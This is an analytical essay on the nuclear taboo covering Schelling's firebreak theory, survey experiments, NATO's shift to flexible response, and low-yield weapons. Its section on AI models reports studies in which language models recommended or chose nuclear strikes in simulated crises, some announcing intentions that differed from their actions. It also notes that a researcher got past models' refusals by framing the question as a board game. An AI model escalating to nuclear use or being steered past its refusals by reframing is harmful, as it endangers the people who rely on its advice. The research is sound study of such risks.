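Tannenwald objects that focal points depend on culture, politics and who the parties are, rather than being natural. In her view, people had to draw the nuclear line before anyone could observe it. An American air force study of October 1945 concluded that the atomic bomb had not changed the basic concept of strategic bombing and was only an additional weapon. Someone who held that view might well not have written "none" in Schelling's game. Other distinctions between kinds of weapon were also available, such as the line the United Nations drew in 1948 around all weapons of mass destruction.

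Schelling is closer to this view than the objection suggests. He wrote that what makes atomic weapons different "is a powerful tradition that they are different". He pointed out that bows and arrows also maim people, but everyone expects armies to use them when it is convenient. His theory explains why a total ban is easier to keep than a partial one, but not how people came to see the ban as obvious. Tannenwald's history of protest and diplomacy fills that gap. She accepts that a total ban fitted fears of escalation better than the selective use that Eisenhower's government was promoting. The two accounts are compatible, and both are probably needed to explain the line.

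A simpler explanation, that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and impossible to defend against, is convincing for hydrogen bombs but doesn't explain why the prohibition extends to the smallest weapons, or even to explosions that would hurt nobody. In the 1970s engineers proposed generating electricity from steam made by exploding tiny hydrogen bombs in underground caverns. Schelling recalled that arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed the idea unanimously and without argument, as though the objections were too obvious to mention. Like the officials who rejected Samuel Cohen's imaginary weapons, they were reacting to the fact that the explosions were nuclear.

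Physics still matters, because people have to be able to recognise where a limit lies. Every weapon in the arsenals of 1960 either used a nuclear reaction or did not, and the reaction leaves radioactive evidence. Without such a physical marker, governments would have to argue about which weapons the rule covered. But the marker does not explain why anyone obeys the rule, because, in Schelling's words, "the authority is in the expectations themselves".

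### Should size decide?

Advocates of small nuclear weapons have long wanted the line to depend on how much damage a weapon does. Dulles wrote in 1957 that it was now possible "to alter the character of nuclear weapons" and to confine their effects largely to chosen targets. The War Zone similarly argues that treating all nuclear weapons as the same ignores how much their power varies, though it acknowledges the risks of rapid escalation and of setting a precedent. The Heritage Foundation (2025) calls the idea that smaller nuclear weapons could never be used "a value judgment".

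This is a fair objection to anyone who says that physics makes such weapons unusable, but Schelling never claimed that. He asked where the two sides would stop after the first use, and an enemy can't tell from one weapon's low yield how large the next will be. He also expected the first use to start a second contest alongside the original one. If the United States had used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, Chinese and Soviet leaders would have wanted to avoid accepting a submissive role in that and every later nuclear confrontation. That could have been reason enough for a nuclear reply, even one with little military value on Quemoy itself.

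Brodie found this kind of reasoning too mechanical. He thought a government should decide on nuclear use by judging what its enemy hoped for and feared, and that tactical use, or the threat of it, was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it. He may have been right about some enemies, since a government losing its nerve might take one small explosion as a reason to stop. But the enemy has to judge intentions too, and Military Strategy Magazine observes that it is easier to tell that someone has crossed the nuclear threshold than to tell what they meant by it. Brodie's approach requires both governments to judge each other's intentions correctly in the first hours of a nuclear war.

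### How an arbitrary line holds, and what would unsettle it

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be stable because both sides recognize it. A line of latitude can separate two armies for the same reason, even though it follows no river or ridge. If leaders believe that war becomes much more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, and believe that their enemies think so too, each will hesitate to cause one. It makes little difference whether the weapons' effects justify the belief.

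The same belief makes a breach more dangerous. In extracts quoted by Isegoria, Schelling warns that people who expect rapid escalation after a first use will be primed for it and may help bring it about. A strong firebreak therefore lowers the chance of a first nuclear explosion but may raise the chance that a second follows.

In 1960 Schelling thought governments could weaken the distinction by acting as though they did not believe in it, though they could not readily destroy it. He described how a government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons could use "nuclear dynamite" widely to move earth in poor countries, or train friendly troops there with real nuclear explosions. The first idea was close to actual policy. The United States tested nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals until the 1970s, and abandoned the programme partly because it interfered with arms control.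 The Soviet Union had carried out more than a hundred explosions for civilian purposes by 1988. The tradition of non-use survived both programmes, which suggests that peaceful explosions damage it less than Schelling feared, at least when governments keep them separate from war.

The line could also weaken if one side relies on it too much. Kahn worried that the West's nuclear forces would decay the longer it refused to think seriously about using them, and that the Soviet Union would eventually see a chance to gain something important by using its own first.

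Using nuclear weapons in war would weaken the line most. Schelling doubted that two enemies who had used them in one war could count on the distinction in the next. Kahn thought the line might survive a single use, but that after two or three it would no longer be a strong barrier in an intense dispute. He didn't expect the first explosion to lead automatically to all-out war, because governments would probably be extraordinarily cautious just after it. He thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second, third or a later use, once nuclear use had begun to seem less exceptional.

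## Do citizens, officials and AI models treat nuclear use as forbidden?

Political scientists have only a handful of historical crises in which to look for a nuclear taboo, so since about 2010 they have also run experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis to hundreds or thousands of people, randomly vary one detail between them, and compare the answers. More recently, researchers have given similar scenarios to AI systems.

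### Citizens and a more effective weapon

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. When the conventional strike had the same chance, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about 39 percent when the conventional strike had a 70 percent chance of success, and to just over half when it had a 45 percent chance.

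Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with few signs that people find their use unthinkable. Those who opposed the strike mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. Four in five people chose conventional missiles when nuclear ones were equally effective, which does show some aversion. But many of them gave up that preference for a better chance of success, and a taboo is supposed to rule out such trades. The scenario was also about as favourable to nuclear use as one could devise, because few civilians would die, the target was itself a nuclear threat, and al-Qaeda could not retaliate.

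In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks the United States, which invades and gets stuck in a ground war. Respondents could continue the war and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million. In each case, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the bombing.

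Another version of the survey replaced the nuclear bomb with a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 people. About 67 percent preferred the raid to the ground war, some 11 points more than preferred the nuclear attack. That gap roughly measures how much it mattered that the weapon was nuclear. Most people who rejected the nuclear attack would apparently have rejected the conventional one too, so their objection was mainly to the killing.

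*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger survey, in which 2,957 Americans read the Iran story in autumn 2024. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. When the text gave no number, about 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Support passed 20 percent at 100 American deaths and reached 50 percent at 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians, support rose from about 15 to 36 percent. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the text mentioned American deaths, but less willing when it mentioned none.

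These levels are lower than in the earlier survey, where a majority chose the smaller strike to save 20,000 soldiers. The difference may not reflect a change of opinion, because the later survey used a different kind of sample, paid volunteers from an online panel. Attitudes to punishment predicted the answers well. People who endorsed at least five of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as people who endorsed one or none. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose it, but most of that gap disappeared among people who endorsed a similar number of these views.

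Later in the survey, everyone chose again, now from all three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 and a nuclear strike killing 2 million. Among people who had first considered only the smaller strike, 32 percent now chose a nuclear strike, compared with 40 percent of those who had first considered only the larger one. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, and everyone had the same final options, so the difference probably comes from what each group had seen earlier. After a proposal to kill 2 million, killing 100,000 seemed moderate, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". This matters for real decisions because a president's advisers choose which options to present and in what order.

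### Enemies that can retaliate

None of the targets in these surveys had nuclear weapons, and neither did those in the American and Indian surveys that Joshua Schwartz describes in Lawfare. In those surveys, between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear strikes even when a foreign country would carry them out. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel about a strike on a terrorist base. Surveys of this kind have generally found a majority or near-majority willing to use nuclear weapons. The British were less willing than the other three publics, and people who valued their compatriots' lives far above foreigners' lives were more willing.

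Support for nuclear strikes is substantially lower when the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko surveyed Americans, Japanese and South Koreans about North Korea and found little support for using nuclear weapons, either first or in retaliation. Lauren Sukin found little support among Americans and South Koreans for using them first against Russia or North Korea. A scholar who co-wrote the 2017 Iran study warned in Washington Monthly against applying its results to North Korea, which could at least hit South Korea, Japan and American troops in the region. One exception is a survey in India and Pakistan that offered low-yield weapons and found substantial willingness in both countries to use them first.

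Information about the consequences also lowers support. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that Americans became less willing to use nuclear weapons, and less approving of their use, after reading a vivid description of a nuclear explosion's effects. Support for bombing the Iranian city fell when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. Some of the approval in other surveys may therefore come from people who had not thought about burns and radiation when they answered. In a real crisis they would probably hear about both, along with arguments that a strike might save soldiers' lives.

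### Officials

Critics have questioned whether surveys of the public are relevant to nuclear decisions, since presidents are not bound by opinion polls. Political scientists tested this between October 2024 and January 2025 on 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs, and on 103 members of the British parliament. They asked each participant to imagine being national security adviser. In the scenario, Iran had attacked American or British bases with nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians, and the president or prime minister was considering a nuclear or a conventional strike on Iranian military sites. The researchers randomly told each participant either that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response or that 81 percent opposed it.

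| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike: public opposed / public in favour | Think their leader likely to prefer one: public opposed / public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government staff | 34% / 57% | 48% / 67% |
| British government staff | 26% / 42% | 37% / 59% |
| British members of parliament | 19% / 35% | 23% / 36% |

The poll changed the advice of both groups of government staff. Its effect on the parliamentarians was about as large as on the British staff, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because there were so few parliamentarians. Participants also tended to think their leader was more willing to strike than they were. An adviser who personally opposes a strike might therefore expect to lose the argument and stop making it, or might look for allies early.

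The story favoured the nuclear option in two ways. The leader had already publicly threatened Iran with a "devastating nuclear response", so choosing conventional weapons meant backing down, and the nuclear strike was more likely to destroy the chemical stockpile. Even so, when the public opposed a nuclear strike, most participants in every group did not think they would advise one.

In a second story, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against an aircraft carrier group and the port of Busan. Participants were more willing to advise a nuclear strike against North Korea than against Iran, and public opinion affected their advice less. This fits a taboo that is stronger against first use than against retaliation, but North Korea's remaining weapons also gave participants a military reason to strike quickly.

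War games come closer to a real decision than surveys do because the players must deal with the consequences of their moves for hours or days while an opposing team responds. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of 26 games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were markedly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the citizens in later surveys, even when the fighting went badly. In some games about Berlin that Schelling helped to run in September 1961, the organisers struggled to get a war started at all. American plans relied heavily on nuclear weapons when these games were played, so the players were not simply repeating official policy. But the enemy in most games was the Soviet Union or its allies, which makes it hard to separate fear of retaliation from moral reluctance.

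### How much an imaginary crisis can show

These experiments are good at showing what changes people's answers because they assign participants at random to different versions of a story. If support rises when a nuclear strike is described as twice as likely to work as a conventional one, and nothing else in the story differs, the greater chance of success caused the rise. The overall level of support is much less informative because it depends on details the researchers chose.

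The survey stories also give respondents certainties that no leader has. They state how many soldiers a strike will save and usually that it will end or shorten the war. Eisenhower's generals could not promise him that an atomic bomb would destroy dugouts in Korea. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that surveys built on fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes and context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 election, using statements Donald Trump had made about nuclear weapons. Unlike a survey respondent, a president would also hear from allies and military commanders and have to take responsibility for the deaths.

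The war games support the idea that leaders would be more restrained than survey respondents, but a real war adds anger, exhaustion and fear of defeat, which respondents don't feel very strongly. The surveys are better evidence about the politics around a leader than about what the leader would do. In a war with heavy American losses against an enemy without nuclear weapons, a president who wanted to use the bomb could probably find a large part of the public willing to accept it, so a decision not to use it would not necessarily reflect public opinion.

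### AI models in a simulated crisis

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of human writing, including both Cold War strategy and accounts of Hiroshima. Armed forces have begun using them for analysis. The models may draft the assessments and options that a decision-maker reads, though hardly anyone proposes letting them decide on nuclear use. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to find out whether the models reproduce people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

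In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. On every turn, it wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

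Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The count includes every option ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those options are threats of strategic attack, so fewer games may have included a nuclear explosion. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

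The models' written reasoning distinguished nuclear from conventional weapons, but it generally described a tactical strike as a useful way to apply pressure and showed the most reluctance about general war. Payne describes this as a much higher firebreak than the one human strategists recognise. One possible reason is that the models learned from a large literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Another is that they lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962.

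The game's rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and a country's reputation afterwards did not affect the score. Human players trying to win under these rules might well have used nuclear weapons too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

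Some of the instructions encouraged nuclear use even more strongly. In one scenario, the model read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it read that the taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Scenarios like these also had deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so the time limit may not fully explain the change.

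### One decision, in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had a model make only one move in a game between two imaginary countries, Alpha and Beta. They compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the last of ten rounds, after nine that the researcher wrote in advance. It can choose any level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that destroys Beta and wins the game. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect the model to win and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

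The versions differ in whether Alpha is losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it will win anyway. Touchent ran each version 30 times on nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table lists five of the models and the share of runs in which each one launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning anyway: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
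| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek behaved much like GPT-5.2, launching in at least 83 percent of runs whatever the language, even when a launch was pointless. Using Japanese lowered the launch rate only for models that sometimes held back in English. Other languages had less consistent effects. For example, French lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning anyway, but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent.

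A further test suggests that the language a model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. Given the English prompt for the version that Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs. It launched in 37 percent when also told to write all its analysis in Japanese, and in 93 percent when told to write it in English. The instruction to write in English, which seems to have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, more than doubled the rate.

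Reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral cost or the deaths of millions, although the prompt had not. Reasoning in English did so less often. Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent notes that the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint. Several models declined to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, which kept such refusals out of the results. Refusing to discuss nuclear use is closer to a taboo in Paul's strict sense than anything the launch rates measure, though it may reflect a general rule against violent content.

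### Advice without a game to win

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models recommended what a real nuclear-armed state should do. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order.

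Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the taboo but worry that such advice could help normalize nuclear threats.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy, since in a smaller check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.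 The answers also varied when questions were repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results suggest how much the setting matters. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, where launching won the game without penalty. In Payne's games, it reached a nuclear strike 17 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. When Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice, with no score and with a nuclear threat available as a milder option, it almost never recommended nuclear use. None of these figures measures the model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in general.

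None of the three studies covers the leading public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Payne had expected newer versions to replace the ones in the tournament shortly. The newer models could be more or less willing to use nuclear weapons than those tested.

### Usefulness, framing and retaliation

People and AI models choose nuclear use more often when it is more useful. Americans' preference for the nuclear strike in Syria rose from about 19 percent to just over half as the conventional alternative got worse. In English-language runs, Claude Opus never launched when Alpha was level or ahead, but launched 90 percent of the time when only a launch could prevent defeat. If they treated nuclear use as forbidden, its usefulness would make little difference. Some people do reject nuclear use in every version, while GPT-5.2 launched in Touchent's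 game almost regardless of the advantage.

Framing also affects both people and models. People were more likely to support a strike killing 100,000 if they had first considered one killing 2 million, and deadlines and the language of reasoning changed what the models chose. Mentioning the victims seems to matter for both. Vivid descriptions of a nuclear explosion made Americans less willing to use the bomb, and Claude Sonnet rarely launched after writing about the moral consequences. The evidence is stronger for people, because researchers randomly chose who read the descriptions.

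Citizens and AI models may respond differently to the likelihood of retaliation. Citizens are much less willing to use nuclear weapons against countries that have them, although that finding comes mostly from comparing separate surveys that used different scenarios. None of the three AI studies varied the enemy's ability to retaliate while keeping everything else the same. Touchent's study excluded retaliation. In Payne's games, both sides had nuclear weapons and the models escalated anyway, but being hit meant losing only simulated forces and territory.

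## How did NATO try to raise the nuclear threshold?

In the 1950s the defence of Western Europe depended on Soviet leaders believing that an American president would use nuclear weapons even against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. NATO's planners thought the Soviet army was too large to stop with conventional forces, so they intended to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons almost at once. During the 1960s the alliance tried to delay the use of nuclear weapons in a war while keeping the threat to use them.

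### Nuclear weapons from the outset

NATO (1954) set out the plan in a paper called MC 48. The military chiefs who approved it warned that any delay in using nuclear weapons, "even measured in hours", could be fatal. They expected an exchange of thirty days or less, in which each side would try to use much of its stockpile, and then probably a longer war with whatever remained. They also believed the weapons favoured the defender. An attacker has to concentrate troops to break through a prepared line, and concentrated troops make a good nuclear target.

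NATO's *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1957), usually called MC 14/2, allowed troops to deal with infiltrations and "hostile local actions" without necessarily using nuclear weapons. But if Soviet forces were involved and tried to widen or prolong the fighting, NATO would use all its weapons, because it had no "concept of limited war with the Soviets".

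This strategy became known as massive retaliation. Writers usually use the name for MC 14/2, but Gregory Pedlow, who edited these papers for NATO, thinks it fits MC 48 better.

The threat became harder to believe as the Soviet Union gained the means to strike the United States. Soviet long-range bombers appeared in the mid-1950s, and in October 1957 a Soviet rocket put the first satellite into orbit, so a similar rocket could carry a warhead to America. French president Charles de Gaulle believed that no American president would "exchange Chicago for Lyon".

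Berlin made the problem urgent. American, British and French troops held the western half of the city, deep inside East Germany, and in late 1958 Khrushchev demanded that they give up their position there. If Soviet troops blocked the road to West Berlin, starting a general nuclear war would be absurd, but doing nothing could mean losing the city. So the three governments began planning smaller responses. NATO later added plans for operations with one to four divisions (each roughly 10,000 to 16,000 soldiers) and for exploding a few low-yield nuclear weapons to show determination.

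### Athens and the recount

In May 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, proposed a new strategy to allied ministers at a closed meeting in Athens. He told them NATO could no longer expect to escape nuclear retaliation if it used nuclear weapons first. According to NATO's published extracts, he said even a local exchange "could have consequences for Europe that are most painful to contemplate". If nuclear war came, he wanted to aim at military forces and spare cities for as long as possible. Above all, he wanted conventional forces that could hold off a major attack, and preferably defeat it.

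Many of his listeners thought this was hopeless, because Western intelligence credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions, while NATO had about 25 ready in Central Europe. In *The Great Strategy Debate*, Kugler (1991) describes how McNamara's staff and the CIA challenged this estimate. Fully equipping 175 divisions would have cost about four times what the United States spent on its own army. The Soviet army also had only about two million soldiers, barely enough to fill the divisions, with nobody left for supply or training. The analysts concluded that at least half the divisions had only 10 to 50 percent of their men.

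The largest likely attack was estimated at 90 to 100 divisions, including East European ones, and most of these were smaller than American divisions. The estimated Soviet advantage at the start of a war fell from 7:1 to between 2:1 and 3:1.

McNamara had a motive for wanting a lower count of enemy forces, since a beatable enemy made his strategy affordable. The US Air Force rejected his staff's most optimistic figures on aircraft. But the West German government, which had every reason to be cautious, had largely accepted the American estimate of the threat by late 1963. Even after the recount, NATO still had far too few divisions. In December 1962 McNamara estimated that it would need about 60 within 30 days of a mass attack, and it had 24, according to The Press' *Conventional Arms* (1962).

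### Enthoven and Brodie

Alain Enthoven, the Pentagon analyst who introduced the term "firebreak", supplied the theory behind the American position. He reasoned that if the firebreak was the last obvious stopping place before the destruction of cities, a government that wanted to avoid nuclear war had to stay on the conventional side of it. It could do so only if its conventional forces weren't about to lose. Strong conventional forces would also shift the decision to Soviet leaders, who would have to give up or start a nuclear war themselves if their attack stalled.

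Brodie objected that this reasoning assumed a war had already begun. He doubted that Soviet leaders would ever send a mass army against an alliance with thousands of nuclear weapons in place, so NATO would be buying divisions for a war that its nuclear weapons already prevented. If the West visibly dreaded nuclear use and spent heavily to avoid it, Soviet leaders who would never risk a nuclear war might even decide that they could risk a conventional one. If they did attack, Brodie still thought that limited nuclear use might stop them.

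NATO's planners found it hard to turn that last idea into a plan. Kugler, who interviewed some of them, reports that they doubted a single warning shot would work. An enemy willing to attack a nuclear-armed alliance had presumably accepted the risk already, and one explosion would not physically stop its tanks. Destroying even one division could require enough weapons to wreck almost everything across 100 square miles. The planners had also reversed MC 48's claim about the defender's advantage. NATO's troops would have to bunch together first to make Soviet troops do the same, and by then the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles to use against them.

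These objections are strong against the idea of winning a battle with nuclear weapons, but weaker against Brodie's main point, which concerned what Soviet leaders would expect before a war. The evidence about those expectations is mixed. A 1964 war plan for the Czechoslovak army, which historians found in Prague after the Cold War, assumed nuclear strikes from the beginning, so the Soviet side was hardly counting on a firebreak then. But in the same decade the Soviet Union began equipping its forces for conventional combat as well, which suggests that its leaders had come to think a conventional war was possible, though it doesn't show that they found one tempting.

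McNamara told the allies in December 1962 that conventional forces had been America's sword in the Cuban missile crisis and nuclear forces its shield. But the United States had been stronger than the Soviet Union in both kinds of force around Cuba, so the outcome fits Brodie's view as well as it fits Enthoven's.

### The view from Europe

European governments shared Brodie's worry, and the war would be fought on their land. In a 1955 exercise called Carte Blanche, NATO air forces simulated dropping more than 300 nuclear bombs, mostly on German soil, which would have killed an estimated 1.7 million Germans. A long conventional war might also have ruined the country. West Germans therefore wanted to prevent war of either kind, and many thought the danger of immediate nuclear escalation was preventing it.

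The European allies disagreed with Washington about how long NATO should be able to fight without nuclear weapons. McNamara wanted forces that could last three months, while the British government wanted enough for a few days. The allies suspected that the Americans, now within range of Soviet missiles, wanted to confine any war to Europe. De Gaulle said so openly. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German defence minister, began talking about a possible German nuclear force.

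Kugler thinks the sceptics misread American motives. But McNamara privately advised Kennedy and Johnson against first use, which suggests that the sceptics were partly right. McNamara writes in *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995) that he believed both presidents had accepted his advice, and that none of the three could say so in public. He was writing three decades later and may have overstated the presidents' agreement. If he was right, the protection that Europeans were trying to preserve was already partly a bluff.

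### Three kinds of response

France blocked any change until 1966, when de Gaulle withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command. The other fourteen members adopted a new strategy, flexible response, in December 1967. NATO's *Overall Strategic Concept for the Defense of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1968), or MC 14/3, describes three kinds of response.

| Response | Purpose | Means |
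|---|---|---|
| Direct defence | Defeat the attack at the level the enemy has chosen | Conventional forces, and any nuclear weapons that governments have authorised |
| Deliberate escalation | Raise the cost and risk until the enemy gives up | For example, opening another front, a demonstration nuclear explosion, or selective nuclear strikes on military targets |
| General nuclear response | Serve as the ultimate deterrent and last resort | Massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and cities |

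NATO would meet anything short of a major nuclear attack with direct defence first. It would turn to nuclear war only after political, economic and conventional military measures had proved insufficient. This threshold was much higher than in 1957, but it was not the barrier that Enthoven wanted. Four of the paper's five examples of deliberate escalation are nuclear, and direct defence could also include nuclear weapons. The planners still described the threat of escalation as the main deterrent to any attack short of full nuclear war.

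They also left open how long the conventional phase should last. This was meant to keep an attacker from predicting its length, and it let the American government envisage a long conventional defence while the West German government envisaged a short one. Allied defence ministers could at least debate such questions in advance in the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in April 1967.

### What NATO built

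NATO added troops during the 1960s, but it also added nuclear weapons. All the figures below are from Kugler, who counts "division equivalents", so they don't match the 24 divisions McNamara cited in 1962.

| | Around 1960 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO divisions in Central Europe in peacetime | 17 (1959) | 24 |
| NATO divisions there after about a month | 22 (1959) | 37 |
| NATO nuclear-capable guns, missiles and aircraft in Europe | 700 (1961) | 1,350 |
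| Soviet and East European equivalents | 300 (1961) | 675 |

Most of the extra divisions came from West Germany's new army and from faster American reinforcement. NATO studies estimated that a purely conventional defence would need 50 to 60 divisions, and the alliance could never have fielded close to that many within a month of mobilising. The build-up gave NATO more time before it would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and made a quick Soviet victory less likely.

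Meanwhile the American stock of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe passed 7,000. McNamara recalled in an interview, WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, that planners in the 1950s had picked "a figure out of the air". He reduced the planned flow of weapons but did not stop it, and when allies accused him of abandoning them, he pointed to the weapons already there. The United States fitted coded locks to weapons in Europe, which made unauthorised use harder but did not change the strategy.

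### The 1982 debate over no first use

Fifteen years later, four former American officials proposed going further. McGeorge Bundy, McNamara, the diplomat George Kennan and the arms control negotiator Gerard Smith published *Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 1982, when large crowds in Europe were protesting against new American missiles. The four argued that nobody had given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest use of nuclear weapons to stay limited. They wanted NATO to strengthen its conventional forces and move towards a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Under their proposal, American nuclear forces would still deter a Soviet nuclear attack.

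Four West Germans replied in the next issue with *Nuclear Weapons and the Preservation of Peace*. They were the scholar Karl Kaiser, the former defence minister Georg Leber, the Christian Democratic politician Alois Mertes and the retired general Franz-Josef Schulze. They argued that the aim was to prevent every war, since a conventional one could also destroy Germany. They said a promise of no first use would let Soviet leaders calculate the risks of an invasion and expect their own territory to escape nuclear attack. It would also separate America's fate from Europe's.

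Both the American and German groups wanted stronger conventional forces and less reliance on early nuclear use, but they disagreed about whether NATO should promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Germans probably overestimated how much a pledge would weaken deterrence, and the Americans how much it would calm a crisis, because Soviet planners would have had to allow for NATO breaking it. NATO kept the option of first use.

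### When the other side is weaker

The conventional balance reversed after 1991. The Soviet Union broke up, its East European allies later joined NATO, and the alliance withdrew most of its nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* puts the number of nuclear weapon types there at eleven in 1971 and one by 2017. Russia would now be the weaker conventional power in any long war with the whole alliance, and it relies on nuclear threats to compensate, much as NATO did in 1954. Pakistan reasons similarly about India.

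At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5 percent of national income by 2035. If the money produces usable forces, it should raise NATO's own nuclear threshold, particularly in the Baltic states, where Russia could gather a local advantage quickly. But the Trump administration wants Europeans to take over most of their conventional defence. If American troops leave before European ones can replace them, NATO could again rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

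The effect on Russia's threshold is harder to predict. Stronger NATO forces make an attack less attractive, so nuclear use might never come up. But if a war did start, Russia would probably begin to lose sooner, and its leaders would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as NATO's planners once expected to do. Russia's restraint during its setbacks in Ukraine is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine cannot threaten Russia's nuclear forces on the scale that NATO could. European governments are also buying long-range missiles, which would help stop an invasion but could make Russian leaders fear for their nuclear forces early in a war.

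## Do low-yield weapons weaken the firebreak?

A government with low-yield nuclear weapons can threaten a nuclear reply without threatening to destroy cities. Supporters of these weapons think this makes nuclear war less likely, because an enemy would expect the reply and hold back. Opponents think that a leader will be more willing to use a small nuclear weapon than a large one, and that one small explosion could lead to many larger ones.

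### The two arguments

Supporters reason as follows:

1. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it.
2. A threat to answer one small nuclear strike by destroying cities is hard to believe, because the enemy could destroy cities in return.
3. An enemy that has small nuclear weapons and is losing a regional war might therefore use one and expect no nuclear reply.
4. A government with small weapons of its own can threaten a reply in proportion, which is easier to believe.
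5. The enemy then has less to gain from first use, so its nuclear threshold rises.

Opponents start from the reasons for restraint:

1. Leaders avoid nuclear use partly because they expect a catastrophe and partly because people find it revolting.
2. A weapon that kills fewer civilians weakens both reasons, so a leader under pressure is more likely to use it.
3. An enemy that suffers a small strike cannot know whether a larger one will follow.
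4. It may therefore reply with something larger, or strike before it loses the chance.

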